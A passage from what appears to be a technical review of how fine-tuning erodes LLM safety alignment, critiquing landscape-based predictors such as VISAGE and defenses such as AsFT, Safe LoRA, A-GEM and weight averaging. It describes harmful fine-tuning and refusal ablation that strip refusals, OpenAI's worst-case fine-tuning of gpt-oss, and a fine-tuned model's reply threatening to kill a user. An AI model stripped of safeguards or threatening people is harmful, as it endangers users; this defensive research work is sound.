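Both descriptions can be true. Springer and colleagues' argument requires a few directions to be much steeper than the rest, while Guo and colleagues measured how steep the steepest one is. If three directions have curvatures of 100, 1 and 1, and training reduces them to 1, 0.01 and 0.01, every direction is 100 times flatter, but the first is still 100 times steeper than the others. Guo and colleagues give their concentration figures only for the models before extra safety training, so we don't know whether the proportions stayed the same.

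The two groups also started from different models. The "baseline" in the curvature comparison appears to be the ordinary instruct model, which Meta had already trained to refuse. If so, the hundredfold drop comes from extra safety training and doesn't show how curvature changes between a base model and its aligned version.

Some of the drop may come from the method of measurement. The Fisher matrix in the Princeton theory averages over replies that the model itself would give. Guo and colleagues used fixed refusals, taken from the same dataset as the extra safety training. As a model learns to reproduce those refusals, their gradients shrink. With a single choice between refusing and complying, and curvature measured along the score that decides between them, the two methods give:

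| Probability of refusing, p | Fixed refusals, (1 − p)² | Model's own replies, p(1 − p) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.0100 | 0.090 |
| 0.99 | 0.0001 | 0.010 |
| 0.967 | 0.0011 | 0.032 |

Raising p from 0.90 to 0.99 lowers the first measure a hundredfold but the second only ninefold. Lowering p from 0.99 to 0.967 raises the first measure about elevenfold. So the reported changes in sharpness could partly reflect how well the model had memorized the refusals. Memorization can't be the whole explanation, because a worse fit alone would tend to raise the measure in every layer, but it rose near the output and fell in the middle.

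Nguyen, Le and Tran report that fine-tuning preserves the shape of the model's loss landscape on harmful content. This can be compatible with sharper last layers, since a landscape can keep its overall shape while its curvature changes at one point.

Flatness before fine-tuning gave little protection. The quadratic approximation predicts that if curvature falls a hundredfold, a model can move ten times as far for the same damage. But after fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples, the Llama model with the most safety training still had an attack success rate of 59.6%, compared with 75.4% for the ordinary instruct model. The Qwen model with the most safety training did worse than its ordinary instruct model, at 67.5% compared with 63.6%. Either the measured flatness mostly reflects how well the models fit the data, or fine-tuning moves them too far for the starting curvature to describe them. In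 the second case, a law derived for short times would not apply either.

The sharpening near the output could be a cause or a consequence of the lost refusals. Guo and colleagues measured curvature before fine-tuning and again afterwards, when the refusals had already failed. Measuring both curvature and the probability of refusing after each update would show which changes first.

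## Does the shape of the basin predict how much safety fine-tuning will remove?

A developer choosing between open-weight models may want to know which will stay safest after customers fine-tune it on data the developer never sees. Low curvature alone is a poor predictor, because the flattest models that Guo and colleagues made were not reliably harder to damage. Peng and colleagues proposed a different predictor, VISAGE, which scores the safety of randomly perturbed copies of a model. Their evidence comes from only two models, both of which lost nearly all their safety, and the score is a weak measure of how wide a basin is.

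### What VISAGE measures

The name stands for "volumetric index for safety alignment guided by explanation". For one random direction, Peng and colleagues define it as

VISAGE = average of (S_max − S(α)), for α between −0.5 and 0.5, subject to S(α) < S_max

S(α) is the attack success rate (ASR) of the copy at α, and S_max is the highest possible ASR, 100%. The copy's safety margin is S_max − S(α). Every α in the range has equal weight, and the range stops at 0.5 because the models were completely broken beyond that point. The final score is the mean over three random directions. For a surface plot, the score averages over both α and β.

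The condition S(α) < S_max, read literally, leaves out any copy with an ASR of 100%. One could also read it loosely and count such a copy as having a margin of zero. The choice decides whether the score depends on a basin's width. Suppose ASR is 0% everywhere inside a basin and 100% everywhere outside it:

| Distance from the model to the edge | Score if unsafe copies are left out | Score if unsafe copies count as zero |
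|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100 | 20 |
| 0.3 | 100 | 60 |

The scores Peng and colleagues published show that they didn't count every copy that wrote broken text as zero, a point the instructions published with their code leave unclear. Copies of Llama-2-7B-chat in the outer fifth of the range wrote broken text, which the keyword search normally counts as a successful attack. If all those copies had counted as zero, the model's score could have been at most about 80, but its published score is 85.32.

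The surface scores provide a second check. The surface plot is a square with sides of length 1, and a circle of radius 0.5 covers π/4 of it, or 79%. If safety never improves with distance, falls equally in every direction, and is gone beyond 0.5, the corners of the square add nothing. Inside the circle, the average margin is no higher than along a line, because more of a circle's area is far from its center than near it. The surface score could therefore be at most 79% of the line score if unsafe copies counted as zero.

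In the conference version of their paper, Peng and colleagues report two scores for each model. The higher one matches the line score they give elsewhere, so the lower one is presumably the surface score.

| Model | Line score | Surface score | Highest possible surface score if unsafe copies count as zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 90.40 | 77.83 | 71.0 |
| Llama-2-7B-chat | 85.32 | 73.26 | 67.0 |
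| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 | 82.04 | 68.87 | 64.4 |
| Vicuna-7B-v1.5 | 77.37 | 64.45 | 60.8 |

All four surface scores are above the limit, so Peng and colleagues almost certainly left the fully unsafe copies out.

The paper also gives Vicuna a score of 77.37 in one place and 73.26 in another. The second number was probably copied by mistake, because the table lists 73.26 as Llama 2's surface score. If so, the two Vicuna figures aren't evidence that repeated measurements of one model differ by four points, and the gap between Llama 2 and Vicuna is 8 points instead of 12.

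### A score that rewards steep edges

A narrow basin can score higher than a wide one when the fully unsafe copies are left out. Suppose one model has 12 copies with an ASR of 0%, six on a gentle slope with an ASR of 50%, and two with an ASR of 100%. Its score is 83.3. Another model has only four safe copies, and the other 16 have an ASR of 100%. Its score is 100, even though its basin is a third as wide and its ASR jumps straight from 0% to 100% at the edge.

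One stray refusal phrase is also enough to bring a broken copy back into the average. Counting every copy would fix this, but the score would still combine the basin's depth and width. A score of 60 could come from a perfectly safe basin that ends at 0.3 or from an ASR of 40% across the whole range.

Peng and colleagues describe VISAGE as an average depth, not a width, and their conference slides do the same. They leave separate measures of width and smoothness to future work. The word "volumetric" in the name is therefore misleading.

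Reporting two numbers would be clearer. One is the distance at which ASR first passes a threshold such as 10%, measured separately in each direction and on each side of the model. The other is the average ASR within that distance. Both can be calculated from the replies VISAGE already requires.

### The evidence from two models

To test the score as a predictor, Peng and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-chat and Vicuna-7B-v1.5 on 10, 50 or 100 harmful examples. The table shows ASR on all 520 AdvBench requests.

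| | Llama 2 | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|
| VISAGE, as printed with these results | 85.32 | 73.26 |
| ASR before fine-tuning | 0.2% | 2.5% |
| ASR after 10 harmful examples | 85.2% | 89.2% |
| ASR after 50 | 90.2% | 94.0% |
| ASR after 100 | 95.4% | 96.7% |
| ASR after 100 harmful and 100 safe examples | 0.2% | 1.2% |

Llama 2 has the higher VISAGE score and the lower ASR in every row, and Peng and colleagues conclude that VISAGE measures the risk of fine-tuning. But both models' ASRs were already close to 100% after ten examples, which left little room for a difference. On the first 80 requests, both reached 100% after 100 examples.

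The differences after harmful training are 4.0, 3.8 and 1.3 percentage points. With 520 requests per model, their 95% margins of error are about 4.1, 3.3 and 2.4 points, so only the 3.8-point difference is clearly larger than random variation in the choice of requests would explain. These margins don't include random variation between training runs. In the *LoX* experiments, runs of one attack on the same model differed by up to 65 points, so a four-point gap between single runs is hard to interpret.

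The result also depends on whether "safer" means a lower final ASR or a smaller loss of safety. After 100 examples, ASR had risen by 95.2 points for Llama 2 and 94.2 for Vicuna, so Llama 2 lost slightly more safety despite its better VISAGE score.

Even if the order is right, VISAGE isn't needed to explain it. Llama 2 started with an ASR of 0.2% and Vicuna with 2.5%, so testing the two unmodified models would have led to the same prediction. The tests with three amounts of training data aren't three independent successes either, because each one compares the same two models.

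### Later studies don't fill the gap

No one appears to have published a correlation, across many models, between VISAGE or basin width and the damage from later fine-tuning. The closest thing to a second test comes from Bach and colleagues, who used VISAGE mainly to track a model during continual training. They measured VISAGE for two aligned models, then fine-tuned both on the same kinds of 3,000-example subsets of Dolly, a set of ordinary instructions. They chose the examples either at random or by the size of the gradient each one produces.

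| | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| VISAGE before fine-tuning | 78.5 | 67.7 |
| ASR before fine-tuning | 2.1% | 3.2% |
| ASR after training on large-gradient examples | 18.4% | 15.1% |
| ASR after training on random examples | 12.7% | 9.8% |
| ASR after training on medium-gradient examples | 5.8% | 4.9% |

Qwen started with a better VISAGE score than Llama but ended with a higher ASR in all three cases. It also lost a larger share of its VISAGE score each time; with random examples, it lost 27% and Llama lost 22%. Starting ASR did not predict the result here either.

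This is weak evidence against VISAGE, just as the comparison of Llama 2 with Vicuna is weak evidence for it. The gaps between the models are at most 3.3 points, and the two VISAGE scores are hard to compare because they cover different ranges of α. For example, a basin that ends at 0.1 in a range of 0.2 looks as wide as one that ends at 0.3 in a range of 0.6, because each fills half of its range.

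Other measures of shape have not been shown to predict the damage any better. The Overlap Score is calculated from the finished weight change, so it can explain damage but can't predict it before training. Chen and colleagues use basin size to derive a bound on lost performance, but the bound holds for every update, so a developer can't use it to predict which of two models will do better on a given dataset.

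We might expect some correlation between the shape of the basin and how much safety fine-tuning removes. If a model gives refusals a probability of 99.9%, its weights can move further in any direction before it stops refusing than if it gives them 60%, so it should withstand both more noise and more training. But researchers could measure that probability without perturbing any weights, and it might predict the loss of safety just as well.

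There is also reason to expect the correlation to be weak. The damage from random noise depends mostly on a model's average curvature, while fine-tuning can move the weights in the directions where curvature is highest. Suppose model A has an average curvature of 1 and a maximum of 100, while model B has an average of 2 and a maximum of 10. Random noise damages A less than B, but a small step in the direction of highest curvature damages A ten times as much as a step of the same size damages B.

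### The training data can matter more than the model

Peng and colleagues call VISAGE task-agnostic because computing it requires no assumptions about the fine-tuning data. This is convenient for a developer who doesn't know what customers will train on, but it also means that the score gives the same forecast for every dataset.

In the VISAGE paper, Llama 2's ASR was 95.4% after training on 100 harmful examples and 0.2% after training on a mixture that included 100 safe ones, although the starting model and its VISAGE score were the same. In the Dolly experiment, the choice of training examples changed Qwen's ASR by 12.6 points, almost four times the largest gap between the two models. Because VISAGE is computed without the fine-tuning data, it can at best rank models that will receive the same training.

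*From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) starts from the data instead and assigns a safety risk to individual training samples. Toxicity filters can catch openly harmful samples, but they miss harmless-looking ones that still weaken refusals. A developer could use these scores to decide which samples to remove, which a single number for the whole model doesn't allow.

*Alignment Forecasting* (2026) predicts the effect of fine-tuning from information about both the data and the model. Its prompt describes a specific failure, such as a type of misaligned answer, with sample multiple-choice questions that test for it. The prompt also includes a training set of 1,000 examples, the fine-tuning settings, a rough measure of the model's capability, and how often the model picks the misaligned option before training. The forecaster estimates the probability that fine-tuning will push that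 rate past a threshold. Because the starting rate is part of the input, a fair comparison with VISAGE would give both methods the same starting information.

### What a fair test would need

Two models aren't enough to validate a predictor, because a random score would rank them correctly half the time. With n models, the chance of getting the whole order right by luck is 1/n!, or 1 in 24 for four models. Real predictors make some mistakes, so the usual measure is a rank correlation, which ranges from −1 for reversed rankings to 1 for identical ones. It is significant at the 5% level if its absolute value is above about 0.65 with ten models, or about 0.44 with 21.

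*TamperBench* tested 21 models, which makes its set a good starting point. Five of them are versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct with added defenses, so the models aren't all independent, and a predictor that only identified model families could do well on the set. *TamperBench* also found signs that training after pretraining affects resistance to tampering in opposite directions in Llama 3 and Qwen3, so researchers should check that a correlation holds within each family as well as across all the models.

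Every model should go through the same fine-tuning more than once. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) fine-tuned models on Alpaca five times with similar settings and plotted the range from the least to the most harmful. If that range is as wide as the gap between two models, one run of each can't rank them. Equal settings may still change one model more than another, since the same learning rate moves small weights proportionally further. Reporting how well each model learned the new task would show whether one stayed safe only because it hardly learned anything.

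The damage also has to stay below the maximum for differences between models to show. Hossain and colleagues searched for the worst result over 40 training configurations for each combination of model and attack, while limiting the loss of general ability. They scored replies from 0 to 1 with StrongREJECT, which rates how compliant, specific and convincing a harmful answer is. Every model scored above 0.74 under its worst attack, which leaves little variation to predict. The average score over all the malicious attacks should vary more between models, and it also reflects how hard an attacker would have to search.

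A more sensitive measure would be the number of training updates before ASR reaches 50%. It would distinguish a model that gets there after five updates from one that takes 50, even if both end near 100%. Researchers can find this number by saving copies of the model during a single run and measuring the ASR of each.

A test of whether basin shape predicts safety loss should include fine-tuning on harmless data, the case that matters most to an ordinary developer. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) fine-tuned Llama 2 and Mistral models on school mathematics, movie-review classification and code. The attack success rate (ASR) rose in both, and rose further when the data also contained harmful samples. A predictor might work for only one type of data, so the test should report separate correlations for harmless and harmful data.

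The ranking can also depend on how safety is measured after fine-tuning. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) compared two judges on models fine-tuned on Alpaca. One judge, a version of Llama Guard, rated whether replies were harmful, and the other rated whether the model had complied. Compliance was generally more common than harm, because some replies were safe without being refusals. The two measures agreed more closely for larger models, perhaps because small models write less coherent replies. VISAGE, as Peng and colleagues calculate it, counts refusal phrases, so it may predict refusals better than harm.

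The replies a model gives when it doesn't refuse can also get worse without affecting the refusal rate. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, GPT-4o-mini refused more often than the open models, but after training on Dolly, one of its replies threatened to kill the user for voting. The original model had made no such threat.

Finally, VISAGE has to beat simpler predictors. Suppose that across many models its correlation with damage is −0.6, so that higher scores go with less damage. Starting ASR has a correlation of 0.7 with damage and −0.8 with VISAGE. The partial correlation shows what VISAGE adds once starting ASR is known:

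(r_VD − r_VA · r_AD) / √((1 − r_VA²)(1 − r_AD²))

V is VISAGE, D is damage and A is starting ASR. With these invented numbers, the result is −0.09. Almost all of the seemingly strong correlation of −0.6 would come from information available from a single test of the unmodified model.

All the predictors should be measured with the system prompt that the fine-tuned model will have. Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1 has a VISAGE score of 20.78 with no system prompt and 86.24 with one optimized for safety. That difference is far larger than the gap between any two of the four original models, so a careless choice of prompt could determine how the models rank.

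### Fine-tuning the model and measuring the result

Instead of computing VISAGE, one could fine-tune each model and test it, which for small datasets doesn't take much more computation. VISAGE requires about 1,600 replies for each of three directions, or about 4,800 in total. Fine-tuning for five epochs on 100 examples processes 500 examples, and training on an example takes roughly three times as much computation as processing it without training. If the examples and replies are of similar length, this is equivalent to about 1,500 replies, and testing adds another 520, for a total of about 2,000. Three repeated runs would take the equivalent of about 6,000.

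Memory is a bigger difference. Creating a random direction for Llama 2 takes about 27 gigabytes on a single A100, a data-center graphics processor, while Peng and colleagues used four A100s for fine-tuning. LoRA would need less memory than full fine-tuning, though its results might not apply to full fine-tuning. VISAGE also has to be calculated only once per model, whereas direct tests have to be repeated for every kind of data. That would be an advantage for a developer with thousands of customers if VISAGE turned out to predict damage across datasets.

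OpenAI used direct testing before it released its gpt-oss open-weight models in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) argue that the usual practice of reporting how often a model refuses is flawed because it tests only the released version. They tried to make the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, as dangerous as possible in biology and cybersecurity, assuming an attacker with technical expertise and a seven-figure computing budget in US dollars.

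Wallace and colleagues first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. With mild tuning of the training settings, its refusal rate fell to almost zero, and it kept its score on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science. They then trained it to answer biology questions using a web browser and to solve hacking challenges in a computer terminal.

The released version of a model can be a poor guide to the fine-tuned version. On one set of free-response questions about biological threats, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, but after fine-tuning it scored higher than human experts. A landscape based on refusals would not reveal this, because it can't measure what the model can do once it stops refusing.

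Overall, the fine-tuned model did worse on the tests than OpenAI's o3, a closed model that OpenAI had rated below its "High" risk level in both areas. In biology, it did slightly better than some other open models. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), its Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that the model had not reached the High level even after this training. The results contributed to the decision to release it.

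An attacker with those resources can probably remove nearly all refusals from any open model. The shape of the basin could still affect how much work that takes, but the risk depends mostly on the abilities the model keeps. A good predictor would be more useful for accidental damage, where the developer isn't trying to remove refusals and may not think to check for them.

Direct tests also have limits. Wallace and colleagues tested only two kinds of risk, and didn't apply the same fine-tuning to the rival open models. They acknowledge that omitting this fine-tuning underestimates what those models could do. The error makes gpt-oss look like a larger advance over its rivals than it was, so it would tend to count against releasing gpt-oss.

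Smaller developers can run a cheaper version. *A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap*, from the research organization FAR.AI, describes a toolkit that removes a chat model's safeguards and compares the result with the original. It removes them by fine-tuning or by refusal ablation, which suppresses the internal activity associated with refusing. FAR.AI warns that the toolkit covers only these two methods and that its small datasets may not reveal all of a model's dangerous abilities.

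A direct test therefore gives a lower limit on the worst possible damage. A model that stays safe in the test might still become unsafe with a different dataset or learning rate. Hossain and colleagues cite a review by Casper and colleagues, which found that developers of defenses often reported that their models withstood thousands or tens of thousands of steps of harmful fine-tuning. When other researchers attacked such models, the best defenses lasted only several hundred steps.

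## Can fine-tuning be kept inside the safe region?

A developer can try to prevent the loss of safety instead of just predicting it. The options include penalizing weight changes in directions suspected of reducing safety, adding examples of refusals to the training data, taking smaller training steps and leaving out risky examples. These methods all require control of the training run, so a company that fine-tunes its own models on customers' data can use them even when some of that data is harmful, but anyone who has downloaded the weights can skip them.

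### AsFT and the narrow safety basin

AsFT (Anchoring Safety in Fine-Tuning) tries to control the direction in which fine-tuning moves a model's weights. It uses the alignment direction, which runs from the base model's weights to the aligned model's, as a guide to which directions are safe. Researchers at Peking University and elsewhere released it in 2025 and published it at the 2026 AAAI conference.

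The idea came from plots of attack success rate (ASR) around three aligned models, with the alignment direction on one axis and a harmful direction on the other. The researchers found the harmful direction by fine-tuning each model on 1,000 harmful examples and subtracting the original weights from the fine-tuned ones. The table gives *AsFT*'s figures for how far each model could move along each axis and stay safe.

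| Model | Alignment direction | Harmful direction |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 0.1287 | 0.0099 |
| Qwen-2-7B-Instruct | 0.6594 | 0.0149 |
| Gemma-2-9B-It | 0.3069 | 0.0046 |

Llama 2's weights could move about 13 times as far along the alignment direction as along the harmful one before the model became unsafe. The ratio is rough because the distance along the harmful direction, 0.0099, is only about one step on the plot's grid. The researchers call this long, thin safe region a "narrow safety basin" and conclude that moving the weights perpendicular to the alignment direction endangers safety.

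The distance measure ignores the sign of the move, so it records only the safer of the two directions. One direction leads back to the base model, which for Llama-3.1-8B is only 0.045 away by a similar measure. If Llama 2's base model is about as close, a move of 0.1287 toward it would go past it. The basin therefore probably extends much farther away from the base model than toward it.

### The penalty and the projection

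During fine-tuning, AsFT minimizes

L = L_task + λ ‖C⊥ ΔW‖²

L_task is the usual training error, ΔW is the change to a weight matrix, and λ (lambda) sets the strength of the penalty. C⊥ is supposed to keep only the part of ΔW that is perpendicular to the alignment direction. For example, if the alignment direction is (1, 0) and the update is (3, 4), the perpendicular part is (0, 4) and the penalty is 16λ. Movement either way along (1, 0) adds no penalty, so a model could move straight back toward its base model without being penalized.

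Safe LoRA, an earlier method, uses the same direction after training has finished. *Recent Advances in Attack and Defense Approaches of Large Language Models* (2024) describes it as projecting the LoRA weights of selected layers onto a "safety-aligned subspace". In the example, this would change the update from (3, 4) to (3, 0). The AsFT researchers argue that such an abrupt edit disrupts features the model has learned across several layers, whereas a penalty lets the model adjust as it trains.

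They compared the methods by fine-tuning Llama-2-7B-Chat on 1,000 examples, mostly from the news-classification set AG News, with up to 20% harmful examples mixed in. They used LoRA and set λ to 1. The harmful score is the percentage of replies to new harmful requests that a classifier judged unsafe. These are the results in the published version of *AsFT*:

| Harmful share of training data | Plain fine-tuning | Safe LoRA | AsFT |
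|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.4 | 2.4 | 1.6 |
| 5% | 16.4 | 1.6 | 2.0 |
| 10% | 17.6 | 5.6 | 4.0 |
| 15% | 24.4 | 4.2 | 6.8 |
| 20% | 46.8 | 20.0 | 6.0 |
| Average harmful score | 21.52 | 6.76 | 4.08 |
| Average accuracy on the news task | 83.26 | 80.98 | 83.78 |

AsFT clearly beats plain fine-tuning here, with no loss of accuracy. Its lead over Safe LoRA in harmful score comes entirely from the 20% mixture. Over the other four mixtures, Safe LoRA averages 3.45 and AsFT 3.6. Almost all the scores are multiples of 0.4, which suggests that the test used 250 requests. The gap at 10% would then be four replies.

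AsFT's lead is larger on school mathematics. When 10% of the training data was harmful, the harmful score was 56.0 after plain fine-tuning, 36.0 with Safe LoRA and 14.4 with AsFT. AsFT also had the lowest score of the three methods on Llama-3-8B, Qwen-2-7B and Gemma-2-9B. When 60% of the training data was harmful, AsFT's score rose to 22.0, compared with 64.4 for plain fine-tuning.

The mathematics results are inconsistent between two tables. In the main comparison, AsFT has an accuracy of 26.0% and plain fine-tuning 23.8%. In a separate table of penalty strengths, the two accuracies are swapped, and AsFT's harmful score at λ = 1 is 3.2 instead of 14.4. Both tables show a large gain in safety, but it is unclear whether the penalty helps or hurts the model's mathematics.

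### Perpendicular does not mean harmful

The case for AsFT rests partly on a comparison of angles. The average cosine with the alignment direction was 0.00063 for the harmful direction and 0.0085 for random directions. The researchers infer that harmful updates are unusually close to perpendicular to the alignment direction, and that the danger therefore comes from moving the weights in perpendicular directions.

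The random figure is far too large for a language model. By the formula for random directions in n dimensions, √(2/(πn)), a cosine of 0.0085 implies

n = 2 / (π × 0.0085²) ≈ 8,800

The expected cosine is 0.00001 for the whole of Llama-2-7B. It is still only 0.0002 for one of the model's 4,096 by 4,096 matrices, which has 16.8 million entries.

The paper doesn't explain how the researchers calculated their baseline, but each value may be an average over tens of thousands of short vectors, such as the rows or columns of the matrices. The absolute cosine of a single random draw typically varies by about 75% of its mean, while the reported values vary by only 0.3%. The rows and columns have 4,096 or 11,008 entries, which would give average absolute cosines of 0.0125 and 0.0076, respectively.

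If the cosine for harmful updates was calculated over the whole model, it is about 65 times the correct random value. Harmful updates would then be slightly less perpendicular to the alignment direction than expected by chance, which is the opposite of what the researchers infer.

The inference would fail even with a correct baseline. Nearly every direction is perpendicular to the alignment direction, including the random directions along which Peng and colleagues found a wide safety basin and probably most directions that teach a model something useful. Finding that a harmful direction is perpendicular to the alignment direction therefore doesn't show that other perpendicular directions are harmful.

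Bach and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing directions only on the 1,000 weights that alignment changed most in each part of the model. In the value matrices of Qwen2.5-7B's last layer, training examples with large gradients had an average cosine of 0.119 with the direction back to the base model, compared with 0.104 for examples with moderate gradients. The effect is small, and they found no such difference in the middle layers.

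### Does the penalty mainly keep updates small?

AsFT could work even if its explanation is wrong. If the alignment direction d is a single vector over all the model's weights, removing the part of an update that lies along d removes one dimension out of billions. Almost the whole update remains, so the penalty is approximately λ‖ΔW‖², an ordinary penalty on the update's size.

In practice, AsFT treats each weight matrix separately. The exact formula for the projection is C = d(dᵀd)⁻¹dᵀ, with C⊥ = I − C, where I is the identity matrix, which leaves whatever it multiplies unchanged. If d is a square matrix with an inverse, C simplifies to I, so C⊥ is zero and there is no penalty at all. The researchers actually use a faster approximation:

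Ĉ = ddᵀ / ‖d‖

This isn't a projection, because doubling d doubles Ĉ, whereas a projection depends only on direction.

A rough calculation shows how little Ĉ removes. AsFT's LoRA runs changed the query and value matrices, which in Llama 2 are 4,096 by 4,096. If a typical weight is 0.02, each matrix has a norm of about 82. If alignment changed the matrix by 4.5%, the overall figure for Llama-3.1-8B, ‖d‖ is about 3.7. The eigenvalues of Ĉ add up to ‖d‖, so its 4,096 eigenvalues average about 0.0009, whereas a true projection has an eigenvalue of 1 for every direction it keeps.

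The largest eigenvalue of Ĉ is also small. The alignment change has a reported effective rank of about 700, meaning that its singular values add up to 700 times the largest one. For a typical matrix, that puts the largest eigenvalue below about 0.03. The penalty is then at least 94% as large as a plain size penalty in every direction, so the alignment direction hardly affects the penalty.

This would explain the result of an experiment that the researchers take as evidence that direction matters. They penalized the part of the update along the alignment direction instead of the perpendicular part, and the harmful score stayed high however large they made λ. But if no eigenvalue of Ĉ exceeds 0.03, that penalty is less than a thousandth as strong as the original at the same λ, so it should have had little effect whichever direction is harmful.

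They also tested a version for models whose base weights are unavailable, which identifies harmful directions from harmful data and steers training away from them. Its average harmful score on the news task was 12.40, compared with 4.08 for the standard version and 21.52 for plain fine-tuning. Blocking a measured harmful direction worked less well than penalizing movement in almost every direction. This may be because most of the benefit comes from limiting the size of the weight change, though the harmful direction may also differ from one dataset to another.

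*AsFT* credits Safe LoRA with a speed-up that suggests it uses this approximation. If so, the same arithmetic applies, and multiplying an update by Ĉ would nearly erase it. *AsFT* applies Safe LoRA to 40 "layers", presumably 40 of the 64 query and value matrices, since the model has only 32 layers. Nearly erasing their updates would bring those matrices close to their aligned values, much like the blending that Farn and colleagues tested. It would also explain why Safe LoRA lowered average accuracy from 87.9% to 72.2% in full fine-tuning.

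Some evidence suggests that the size of the update isn't the whole explanation. In *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning*, Kim, Kwak and colleagues (2025) added an ordinary penalty on update size when fine-tuning Llama-2-7B-Chat on Dolly. The penalty lowered ASR only from 15.96% to 14.42%, and it lowered the model's usefulness score from 4.46 to 3.81 out of 10. With Alpaca, it didn't change ASR at all. They tested full fine-tuning on harmless data and don't give the strength of the penalty, so the comparison with AsFT is loose. Still, if size were all that mattered, a penalty strong enough to reduce usefulness should have reduced ASR more.

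A direct test would replace d with a random matrix of the same norm and leave everything else in AsFT unchanged. If the harmful score stayed the same, developers could use a plain size penalty and wouldn't need the base model. The researchers don't report such a test or the length of the updates with and without their penalty.

### Mixing in safe examples

Another approach is to train on refusals along with the new data. In Peng and colleagues' experiment, adding 100 safe examples to 100 harmful ones kept both Llama 2 and Vicuna about as safe as before fine-tuning. The safe examples push the weights toward refusing while the harmful ones push them toward complying.

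The proportion of safe examples in the training data seems to matter. The *AsFT* comparison includes SafeInstr, a method that added one safe example for every ten harmful ones. It lowered the average harmful score on the news task only from 21.52 to 16.16. The two experiments differ in their models, training methods and judges, but the contrast suggests that a few refusals can't outweigh many examples of compliance.

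Harmless training data needs less of a counterweight. When Kim and colleagues mixed safety examples into Dolly, ASR fell from 15.96% to 4.81%, and usefulness fell only from 4.46 to 4.30. They also tried A-GEM, a method from research on how networks forget old tasks. At each step it compares the gradient g of the new task with the gradient r of the error on safety examples. If the two conflict, meaning that g · r is negative, A-GEM removes the conflicting part:

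g′ = g − (g · r / r · r) r

If g is (1, −1) and r is (0, 1), their dot product is −1, so g′ is (1, 0), and training continues without the part of g that would have made refusals less likely. Removing this part lowered the attack success rate to 0.58%, but usefulness fell to 3.81. The model also correctly handled only 67.6% of harmless requests that resemble jailbreaks, compared with 80.5% after plain fine-tuning.

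Most methods that use safety data limit the average safety loss, which can be low despite a few serious failures. Suppose fine-tuning raises one model's loss by 0.01 on each of 100 requests, and another's by 1 on a single request and not at all on the rest. The average increase is the same, but only the second model may have stopped refusing a request it used to refuse. *Beyond Average Safety* (2026) proposes instead to limit how often safety gets worse, using a chance constraint, which caps the probability of an unwanted event. It reports better task performance and fewer safety regressions than with standard weighted or constrained training.

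### Smaller steps and averaged weights

A developer may be able to avoid much of the damage just by changing the training settings. Kim and colleagues varied the learning rate, the batch size and the number of batches over which gradients were combined before each update. Lower learning rates and larger batches made training smoother, and the researchers added epochs to make up for slower learning. The best settings for Llama-2-7B-Chat on Dolly cut ASR from 15.96% to 4.62% and raised usefulness from 4.46 to 4.89. On Alpaca, ASR fell from 18.46% to 8.08%, with a small loss of usefulness.

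They argue that poor optimization, rather than an inherent trade-off, often causes the loss of safety. By contrast, *Fundamental Safety-Capability Trade-offs in Fine-tuning Large Language Models* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2025) derives theoretical limits on how much safety and capability a developer can have together. Both can be right, since common training settings may fall well short of the best compromise those limits allow.

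The data can matter as much as the settings. With no special precautions, training on 15,000 examples from Orca, another set of general instructions, left ASR at 0.0%, and training on 50,000 left it at 0.19%. *Benign Samples Matter! Fine-tuning On Outlier Benign Samples Severely Breaks Safety* (2025) found that with examples chosen for their unusual influence on the model, harmfulness rose to a plateau at learning rates above 0.00005. Harmfulness peaked at 50 to 100 examples and declined with more, perhaps because the extra examples had less to do with safety.

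Learning rates may also explain why studies disagree about whether longer training makes models less safe. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* cites one study in which harmfulness fell slightly between one epoch and five, and another in which it tended to rise with more epochs. Kim and colleagues found that the attack success rate stayed high over extra epochs at a learning rate of 0.00005, but fell from 15.56% to 8.56% at a lower learning rate. More training therefore doesn't always make a model less safe, although they also found that models farther from their starting weights tended to have higher attack success rates.

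Their second proposal is to average the weights during training. They print the rule as an exponential moving average:

θ_avg ← η θ_avg + (1 − η) θ_t

θ_t is the model after step t, and η sets how much of the old average to keep. The average starts at the aligned model. The table compares attack success rate (ASR) on AdvBench after fine-tuning on Dolly.

| Model | Plain fine-tuning | Best settings | Weight averaging | A-GEM |
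|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 15.96% | 4.62% | 2.50% | 0.58% |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 63.46% | 13.27% | 3.08% | 2.50% |
| Phi-3, 3B | 49.04% | 18.27% | 1.54% | 4.62% |

Weight averaging did better than tuning in all three models and, unlike A-GEM, needs no safety data. Averaging protects less well against jailbreaks. On jailbreak prompts from WildJailbreak, the averaged Qwen model still had an attack success rate of 70.55%, compared with 83.10% after plain fine-tuning.

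These results are hard to explain with the rule as printed. With η = 0.25, the setting Kim and colleagues found best, the aligned model's share of the average falls below one millionth after ten steps. One pass through Dolly takes hundreds of steps, so the average should end up almost identical to the plain fine-tuned model.

The results look more like what would happen if the method pulled the weights back toward the original model at every step. If each pull covered a quarter of the distance, a model taking equal steps in one direction could never get farther than three steps from its starting point. Weaker or less frequent pulls should protect the model less, and ASR did rise from 2.70% to 10.19% with η = 0.01, and to 12.69% when the researchers averaged only every tenth step. They describe their method as applying momentum "to the original model parameters", which fits this reading. A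 developer who implements the formula literally may not get the same protection.

### Choosing which examples to train on

Bach and colleagues change the data instead of the training method. For each batch, they

1. calculate the model's loss on every example, and keep those within one standard deviation of the mean, about 68% of the batch;
2. calculate the length of the gradient that each remaining example produces;
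3. train on the examples closest to the median length, a fifth of the original batch.

The idea is that a large gradient marks an example whose answer differs greatly from what the aligned model would write, so learning it may undo some of the alignment. The method was tested on three models, each fine-tuned on four tasks in turn: general instructions, mathematics, medical questions and reading comprehension. The table shows ASR on AdvBench, averaged over the four stages and three runs.

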